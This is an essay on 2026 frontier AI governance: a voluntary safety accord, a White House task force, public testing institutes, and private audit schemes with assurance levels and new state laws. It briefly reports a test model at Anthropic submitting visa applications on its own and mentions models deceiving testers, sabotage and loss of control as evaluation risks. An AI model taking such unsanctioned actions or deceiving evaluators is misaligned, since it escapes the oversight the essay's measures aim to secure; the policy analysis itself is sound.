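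"Alignment" in the first row means how far a model behaves as its developers intend. That commitment covers training as well as public use, so it applies to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which the June order did not cover. The commitments also name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which is more specific than most international declarations are.

The four layers resemble how banks and other large companies manage financial risk. Staff run the controls, a separate team checks them, outsiders check both, and directors learn the results without relying on the managers responsible. This arrangement gives an engineer who finds a serious problem somewhere to take it, and it prevents a chief executive from being the only person who decides whether a control works.

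The dates also help. As things stood in September, a company could have claimed indefinitely to be working on its promises, but from 1 January anyone can ask whether it has named an auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the American news outlet Semafor, which judged that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is fair, but a company that hires an auditor on time will have kept that promise even if the auditor has not yet examined anything.

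### What the accord leaves undefined

The most important gap is that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer installs a filter that it expects to stop half of all requests for help with a cyberattack. If the filter stops half, an auditor could truthfully confirm that it is operating as intended, but nothing in the accord would let the auditor add that half is too few.

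A written standard could settle how many is enough. The six companies have promised "minimum internal standards" by the end of January, but each company's minimum may be different because the standards are internal. The companies will also have hired their auditors a month earlier. Choosing an auditor early does no harm, and a good one might spot a requirement too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standard will later be checking some of its own work, and it may also face pressure because the company pays it.

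It isn't clear what the controls must cover, either. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December meeting, notes that the "key areas" to monitor have not been fully defined. Cybersecurity is certain to be one of them, but they may not include, for example, a model deceiving its own testers. A company could publish a sensible roadmap for preventing hacking and leave deception out.

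The accord is just as vague about what happens after a bad result. The internal team and the board committee must see that staff fix problems, but the companies did not promise to hold back a model in the meantime. OpenAI's own framework is stricter because it can hold up a release. The companies also did not promise to publish audit findings. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but people who never see the findings have to rely on the companies' assurances.

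All of this fits the administration's policy. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirement. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered.

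The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", and that they would carry them out whether or not anyone required it. For supporters, the best feature of a voluntary start is that companies try out the controls first, and legislators can then copy the ones that work into law. This plan depends on someone outside the companies seeing the results. If the audits stay private, Congress will know little more about good controls in 2028 than it does now. How companies have treated earlier pledges also matters, because a promise with no penalty depends on the company's willingness to keep it.

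### Pressure from the task force

In practice the administration has exercised some control over the companies. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). After a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, the task force took its first action and told AI companies to report and immediately correct any such behaviour. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

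The accord's four commitments include no duty to tell the government about incidents, a gap the task force was filling less than two weeks after the signing. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but they have not set out a penalty. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of the vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, will build a system through which companies can warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. A White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

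A reporting system could bring together information from several companies, which the voluntary approach badly needs. An official who receives reports from all six can notice a weakness that recurs across companies, whereas each developer sees only its own accidents. But companies are more likely to report honestly if they know what will happen to them afterwards, and the export controls of June and the stern warnings of October leave that uncertain.

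### Antitrust law and joint standards

The companies also agreed in the accord to meet regularly and develop shared safety standards. In principle, one shared minimum could replace six internal ones. But setting shared standards is risky under American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

On 18 September, eleven days before the signing, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). That will be hard to prove from public statements alone, since several people can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. An agreement would be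 easier to prove if competitors drew up a written standard together, because it would be on paper.

A standard's legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do with it. Companies that share a method for testing whether a model can help make a chemical weapon each remain free to release whatever they like. If they agree that nobody will release a model until it passes, they are jointly keeping a product from their customers, and that agreement is the most likely to end up in court. It would also do the most for safety, because a test is little use as a safeguard if failing it has no consequence.

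Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work does not have to wait for one. Altman is right about the steps with deadlines in December and January, since a company can form a team, hire an auditor and convene its directors without speaking to a competitor. Amodei's request makes more sense for a common release threshold, because a developer that holds back a model on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has good reason to ask the others to accept the same limit.

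In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could shelter deals on prices or release dates that have little to do with safety. Guidance avoids that danger by telling companies in advance which kinds of cooperation the authorities will not challenge. Andrew Ferguson, who already helps to lead the task force, chairs the FTC, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. But FTC guidance would not stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September.

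A public rule would largely avoid the problem. If Congress or a regulator set the release threshold, each company could comply without agreeing on anything with its competitors.

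## The case for evaluation run and paid for by governments

A public release threshold is useful only if someone can measure models against it. Supporters of government testing want publicly funded state bodies to do the measuring. The main bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Department of Commerce.

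### What a public tester can offer

A private auditor that gives a client bad news may lose the next contract, but a government institute has no client and loses no income over an unwelcome finding. It can also study questions that no single company would pay to answer. For example, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of open models, which anyone can download, with that of the best closed ones. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A hospital can use the latest estimate to judge how long it has to fix its systems before criminals can run an equally capable model on their own computers. The institute costs each British resident less than £1 a year, and anyone can read what it publishes.

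Governments also hold secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, which a tester may need to recognise a dangerous answer. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no American state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal with the same title, accepts that these advantages are real. But Khan warns that the security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that would let testers use the secret information don't yet exist in usable form.

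Khan also makes the best practical argument for government testing. The US government relies on private assessors to check cloud-computing services because there are too many for officials to check themselves. But there are only about five frontier AI developers, so a government team could start sooner than a new audit industry and would be easier to keep independent. Khan adds that the workload could grow as companies produce more versions of their models and use more of them internally, in which case a mix of public and private testers would be reasonable.

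In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the British AI minister, argues for building this capacity by comparing it to factory inspection. Early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows a weakness in AISI, the minister's own institute, which needs a developer's permission to test a closed model before release. The factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill.

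### How a government evaluation works

The work starts with an access agreement. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. AISI has similar agreements with the major developers, and all of these agreements are voluntary.

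The developer then gives the testers access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Testers measure what the model can do and look for ways around the safeguards. They tell the developer about the weaknesses they find so that its engineers can fix them, and the institute may publish a report. The developer usually describes the outside tests in its system card, a document released with the model that covers its abilities and risks.

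AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 went through most of these stages. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because it could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses* lists AISI among the few users with access. After tests that included the 32-step simulated network attack, AISI judged Mythos Preview "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

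In an open letter on 15 April, two ministers passed the warning to British companies and advised them on how to protect themselves (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). Liz Kendall, one of the two, later said that the evaluation had made many other countries keen to learn from AISI (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). A minister told the House of Lords that AISI also had access to Anthropic's next models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

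The April evaluation gave defenders an early warning from a source with no product to sell. It didn't determine whether Anthropic could release the model, because Anthropic had already chosen to limit access and AISI had no pass mark to apply. Even a worse result would not have obliged the company to act.

Developers' documents suggest that government testing finds real problems. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, notes that the system cards for Mythos and Fable and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. The lack of CAISI findings is a poor measure of its work, though, because a developer might leave classified findings out of a public document.

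### Budgets, staff and powers

The three bodies differ most in their legal powers. The AI Office can require a developer to cooperate, while the other two can only ask.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £60 million for 2026/27; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $15 million for 2026 | €46.5 million to set up, in 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2026; about 250 people in all in August 2025 | No public figure found | More than 125 in autumn 2025, with 35 more planned |
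| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, order changes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines |
| Access to closed models | By agreement | By agreement | Can require it |
| Publication | Publishes research and some test results | White House reportedly stopped its model reports in June 2026 | Must protect trade secrets and source code |

The British budget and the 2026 staff figure are official. DSIT, Britain's science ministry, allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT 2025). DSIT (2026) gives the number of technical staff and reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the extra money but not the period over which AISI will spend it. The figure for CAISI's budget comes from Transformer, and a third of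 that budget is half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The AI Office's figure comes from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by CFG, a European think tank. It is an old set-up budget, so it is a poor guide to the office's current spending.

Transformer reported in mid-2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding claim is right for 2025/26. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* uses an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, converting £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is $89 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million. AISI's original £60 million for 2026/27 gives a ratio of 5.4, and the new money will raise it. If AISI spends the new £120 million evenly over the three years from April 2027, its yearly budget will be about nine times CAISI's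 present one.

The staffing claim is plausible, but Transformer gives no CAISI headcount to check it against. If AISI still had about 250 people, the claim would mean that CAISI had at most 83.

The AI Office's powers became much stronger on 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a severe risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code. It can order the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

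Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include refusing access. The often-quoted 7% maximum applies to forbidden uses of AI. The Act doesn't make developers wait for a government test before releasing a model, and the AI Office doesn't routinely check models before release, but it can act against a dangerous model on the market. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply with the rules.

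Other countries have smaller or less developed institutes:

- Japan's institute is part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency and works on how to design and carry out evaluations.
- Singapore built its institute on a Digital Trust Centre that received S$50 million in 2022, and had already tested a frontier model by 2024.
- Canada set aside C$50 million for its institute over the five years from 2024.
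- India announced an institute in January 2025 that works through universities and other research bodies.

### When a company or another government says no

AISI's dependence on permission became a practical problem in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. AISI had no legal power to demand the model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed AISI. Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the matter in Parliament. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI.

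Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 12 October Narayan said that AISI would keep its access to models before their release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

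AISI kept its access, but the episode shows that even a willing developer may not be free to grant it. A British law requiring access would deal with a company's refusal, but it would be much less effective if the American government forbade the company to comply. Britain could then ban the model from its own market, but British users would lose access to it. Open models are an exception, because an institute can download and test them without asking anyone. CAISI, for example, has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

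Access also does little good if nobody acts on the results. In a Commons exchange included in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's testing of models had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. That answer is fair, since AISI concentrates on security and isn't responsible for policing images. For the same reason, the public can't treat an AISI test as a general certificate of safety.

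### Pay, politics and independence

The AI Office has had the most visible trouble with hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, found posts there paying $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission could consider only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities.

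Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, whose job includes evaluating general-purpose models, closed in December 2024. The post was still vacant the following autumn, after the AI Act's rules for these models had taken effect, though the office may have filled it since. AISI avoided some of these hiring difficulties because it could pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025. The AI Office's problems therefore come partly from the Commission's own employment rules, which the Commission could change more easily than it could match the companies' salaries.

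Another problem is that the people who know most about frontier models usually work for the developers, and may want to return to them after working for an institute. Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules, and waiting periods before officials take jobs with companies they have tested. Without these, a tester might be lenient with a future employer even though the institute has no paying clients.

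Governments also have interests of their own. CAISI's parent department is responsible for promoting economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that a profitable American product is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI, and there is no evidence that the gift has affected any test, but a government that accepts such help has something to lose by offending the companies.

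Political interference has been more direct at CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it and changed its priorities. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements without explanation. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

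CAISI continued testing, and two of Transformer's sources said its research continued too, but its test results seem to have had little influence. It apparently tested Anthropic's model only days before the June export controls on Mythos and Fable, but a group of presidential advisers and cabinet members decided on the controls. If CAISI stopped publishing, officials could still read its reports, but taxpayers couldn't see the results of the tests they pay for, which would remove one of the main advantages of public funding.

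AISI publishes more, but Parliament has had trouble questioning its staff. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained to AISI's director that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when the MPs were away. This matters less than the changes at CAISI, but no statute sets out what AISI must report to Parliament or how quickly. A law could give such an institute a fixed-term director, a secure budget and a duty to publish, which would make it harder for a minister to suppress a result.

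### A compulsory test without the power to block

In June 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed making CAISI's testing compulsory. Once CAISI had the expertise and capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for testing before release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would make the final decision and publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

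Suppose CAISI finished on time and found that attackers could easily get around a model's safeguards. The developer could release the model anyway, but its customers would know about the warning, and so would a court if somebody later sued. That would improve on the present system, in which a developer can refuse the test. The warning would work best for harms that are serious but limited, because a company has a reason to avoid bad publicity and damages. Khan points out that it would be weakest against catastrophes, since paying damages after a biological attack does not undo the attack.

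If CAISI missed the deadline, there might be no findings to publish, so the duty to disclose would do little for the public. A developer would also gain from submitting its model when CAISI was busy or answering the testers' questions slowly. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Congress could also have the review period begin only when the developer has provided everything the testers need, and require the developer to tell customers if CAISI never completed the evaluation.

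OpenAI opposes giving CAISI a veto because it thinks no single institution should be the gatekeeper for new models. An agency with a veto might use it for political ends, or delay a safe model because of a faulty test. But the American government already intervenes in releases. It did so with Mythos and Fable, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Denying CAISI a veto would leave that power with officials who know less about the models. A narrow veto with written criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal would be a better safeguard against abuse. Anthropic has proposed a system closer to this, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

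### How many testers it would take

A compulsory test needs enough people to carry it out, with or without a veto. The number depends mainly on how often companies release models. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos and Fable by mid-June, and Mythos 5.1 by early September, a rate of roughly five major releases a year.

The estimates below assume that a team covers the five risks in OpenAI's proposal: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; and progress towards AI that improves itself. The middle case allows four specialists for each risk. They spend six weeks on each model, with four for testing, in line with the 30 days of access under the June order, and two for preparation and writing. Each release also needs one retest after an update, which takes a third as much work. Specialists work 44 weeks a year and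 spend half that time on evaluations, because they also have to design new tests. All these figures are assumptions except the count of five developers, which is Khan's.

| | Light workload | Middle | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Full evaluations a year | 15 | 20 | 42 |
| Specialists on each evaluation | 15 | 20 | 25 |
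| Weeks for each evaluation | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Person-weeks for full evaluations | 1,125 | 2,400 | 6,300 |
| Person-weeks for retests | 375 | 800 | 2,100 |
| Weeks each specialist can give a year | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| Specialists needed | 50 | about 145 | about 380 |

In the middle case, the agency needs 3,200 person-weeks a year, or about 145 specialists at 22 weeks each. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has evaluated more than 30 models since late 2023, roughly a dozen a year. It could probably handle the light workload but not the middle one, unless it cut back its research.

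Releases also come in clusters. With 20 evaluations a year lasting six weeks each, an average of 2.3 are in progress at once. If companies chose their dates independently, the chance of four or more being in progress at once would be about 20%, based on a Poisson distribution. The true chance may be higher, since rivals often release models close together. Four evaluations need 80 people, but the agency would have only about 73 available if half its specialists were working on evaluations, so it would have to borrow people from research.

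With 50 specialists and the middle workload, CAISI could complete only nine of the 20 full evaluations a year, even if it did no retests. Under OpenAI's deadline rule, the other 11 models could go on sale without a completed government evaluation.

AISI's spending gives a rough idea of the cost. Its £66 million budget for 2025/26, divided among about 250 people, comes to $354,000 per person, including computing and grants. About 36% of its staff were technical in August 2025. At the same cost per person and share of technical staff, an agency with 145 specialists would need about 400 people and roughly $140 million a year. An agency with fewer support staff could be cheaper, but higher American salaries and secure computers for classified work would raise the cost.

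The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI, which on these figures would fund about 100 specialists. They could evaluate and retest 14 of the 20 models. A narrower bill, which a House committee considered in June, would allow $20 million, enough for about 20 specialists, who could complete fewer than four full evaluations a year. Pay could exceed even the larger budget, because 145 specialists on $1 million each would cost $145 million, excluding computers.

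AI agents could take over part of the testing and reduce the staff needed. But someone would have to supervise those agents, as AISI has done through live monitoring since its accident in August.

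## The case for private auditors under public supervision

Governments that can't hire enough specialists to examine AI developers could let private firms do it and supervise those firms. Many countries already check company accounts this way. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out how this could work for AI, and later that year Illinois passed a law requiring yearly audits. Some of the paper's 48 authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that could win audit contracts, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

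They prefer private auditors partly because governments struggle to hire and keep experts, as the vacancies at the EU's AI Office show. They also want to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. Khan's point that there are only about five frontier developers weakens the argument about hiring, but less so if each company needs an audit lasting months as well as tests of its models.

### Why publishing more is not enough

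Brundage and colleagues support making companies publish more, which would be simpler than auditing them, but think it can't replace an audit. A company that explained exactly how its filters catch questions about chemical weapons would help people evade those filters. Developers also keep some models for their own staff or a few customers, and outsiders learn nothing about those by testing the public product. Even when a company publishes test results, it may leave out the test conditions or the less flattering results.

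At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has, and some developers didn't name the evaluators they used. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read secret material and publish a conclusion about it. The public would have to trust the auditor, and much of the proposal is about how to justify that trust.

### What an auditor would examine

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk:

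- **Misuse:** people deliberately use a model for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or other crimes.
- **Unintended behaviour:** a model does something harmful that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files.
- **Information security:** thieves copy a model or customers' data, or saboteurs tamper with a model.
- **Social harms:** people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, for example, or a chatbot encourages self-harm.

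The team compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Every incident fit the list except minor ones and those involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. This check is useful, but past incidents can't show whether the list covers dangers that haven't happened yet. The team deliberately left out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, and concentrated on harms that an auditor can trace to a company's decisions.

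For each risk, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The auditor would examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and management, because a company with a safe public product can still have a badly protected server. Records of computing use may reveal a large model that the company never mentioned, and interviews may reveal that managers routinely overrule the safety team. Thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers, and no test of a public chatbot would have revealed the thefts.

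Audit findings would also expire. The auditor would review slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious accident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the settings that change most often. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings, and would lapse if any of those conditions changed. For example, if an auditor approved a filter in March and the company loosened it in April because it was blocking legitimate questions, customers would see that the March finding no longer applied.

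It is hard to decide how large a product change must be to cancel an audit's findings. Developers adjust their products constantly, so a strict rule could cancel findings every week until customers stopped paying attention, while a loose rule would leave outdated findings in force. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a threshold.

### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" could mean three weeks of testing or several years of inspection. The proposal therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has checked directly.

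**AAL-1, limited assurance,** takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor can question several versions of the model, switch safety filters on and off, and read the model's written reasoning. The company also provides a few internal documents and interviews with key staff. The auditor has to trust the company's account of how it trained the model and assume that staff do what the documents describe. The auditor can conclude that the system showed no glaring problems in the tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out one of the first audits at roughly this level when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

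**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes at least several months and covers the company's wider practices. The auditor sees samples of the training and testing logs, records of release decisions, and the company's safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe). The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that customers receive the model that was tested. The auditor can then conclude that the company ran the tests it described and followed its own release rules, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. The audit would expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a well-planned fraud.

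**AAL-3, high assurance,** involves an audit lasting several years. Auditors may examine any system or decision, including the inner workings of every model, and they follow training runs and major decisions as they happen. They have to trust that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They could conclude, for example, that the company has done no secret training runs above an agreed size.

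**AAL-4, very high assurance,** is for cases in which the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make surprise inspections, use logs that reveal tampering, and take apart samples of the hardware. They could determine that a company is respecting a limit even when it has a strong incentive to break it. They still rely on well-studied cryptography, and could miss a new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety.

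The team roughly estimates that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. It considers AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

Labelling audits in this way deals with a familiar problem in accounting, where many people believe an audit rules out fraud although auditors promise much less. A label would help only if customers knew what it meant. Otherwise, they could easily read "AAL-1" on a company's website as stronger assurance than a few weeks of testing can provide.

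### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer says, "Before release, we tested whether this model could help a beginner break into a company network, and it stayed below our limit."

An AAL-1 auditor might spend three weeks running separate hacking tests, with the filters on and then off, and read the company's summary of its own results. If the model gives little help, the auditor can report finding no evidence that it makes a beginner dangerous, which supports what the company says about the model. But the auditor's only evidence of what happened before release is the company's summary.

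Suppose the company ran its test four times, the model exceeded the limit once, and staff reported only the other three results. The AAL-1 auditor would probably miss this. An AAL-2 auditor could find the omitted result in the logs, or get a different result when repeating the test, and could then ask who decided to leave it out. The auditor might report that the company broke its own release rule, even if the model turned out to be fairly hard to misuse.

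If staff had also deleted the records of the fourth run, the AAL-2 auditor might not notice, because they see only samples of the logs. An auditor would probably need AAL-3 access to find the gap, because that level provides the complete logs with cryptographic proof of their origin. A higher level gives better evidence about whether the company stayed below its limit, but someone still has to decide whether the limit was low enough.

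### Who would check the auditors

Supervision matters because private auditors have failed badly before. Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors failed to prevent. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges and inspects their work.

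Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would write auditing standards, accredit auditors, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. It could check the quality of an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. The body would be a private non-profit, which could pay more than a government agency, but a government would have to approve its standards. Many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to prevent either industry from controlling the body. Several governments might also share the power to appoint and remove board members.

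The threat of losing accreditation would be weaker if only a few firms could audit developers. A supervisor that removed the accreditation of one of three capable auditors might leave some developers with nobody to audit them, so it could be reluctant to act. Brundage and colleagues hope to increase the supply of auditors by training academic researchers and by having large accounting firms work with small specialist testers. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole report, including the parts that subcontractors wrote.

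Such a body may take years to set up. In the meantime, the team is relying mainly on customers, investors and insurers to demand audits. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), for example, has proposed a standard that would help insurers offer better terms to businesses whose AI models have passed an audit. Accountants may be well suited to checking records and management controls, but they would need specialists to judge whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

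Brundage and colleagues also found that existing law contained few demanding requirements for auditors to apply. Most rules required a company to have a safety policy without specifying how good it had to be. The laws of 2026 only partly fill that gap.

### What the new laws require

Three states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and a federal bill would go further. Several of these texts refer to an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government has licensed or recognised as competent to assess AI.

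| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 2028 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 | Enacted in 2026 | Federal bill of 22 July 2026 |
| Who needs an audit | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Nobody | Frontier developers above set levels of revenue and AI spending |
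| Who audits | A competent third party; no licence needed | Registered auditors, some of them recognised as IVOs | Under study | A third party; also a licensed IVO for the largest developers |
| Access | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | By agreement with the company | None set | Necessary records, staff and systems |
| Penalty for the developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None for going without an audit | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

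#### Illinois

Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and whose revenue passed a set threshold in the previous year. These companies include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

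Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any important departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

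The Act has the same weakness as the White House accord, because a company must explain how it sets its danger thresholds but may set them as high as it likes. This is still better than an unchecked promise, because the company must publish its framework and can be fined for breaking it. Critics can object to a lenient threshold, and the auditor checks whether the company follows the framework.

The access provisions are also weaker than they appear. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the Act doesn't expressly mention interviews or access to the models. A company could argue that its documents are enough. It may also make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes, which would make it hard for another auditor to check their conclusions. State officials receive only the redacted report.

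Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, and equals 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The Illinois audit may well cost less, since it mainly concerns compliance, but a fine of that size won't deter a large developer. Bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent. A poor audit result doesn't by itself prevent the company from releasing a model.

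#### California and Virginia

California has started by regulating the auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognising IVOs, covering technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example after misleading reports or cybersecurity lapses. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly allows developers to operate without an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

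The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that firms must register before offering or conducting an AI audit. An earlier version, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, restricted auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

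Running such a scheme costs money even if the state does no testing. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, between a third and two-thirds of CAISI's budget.

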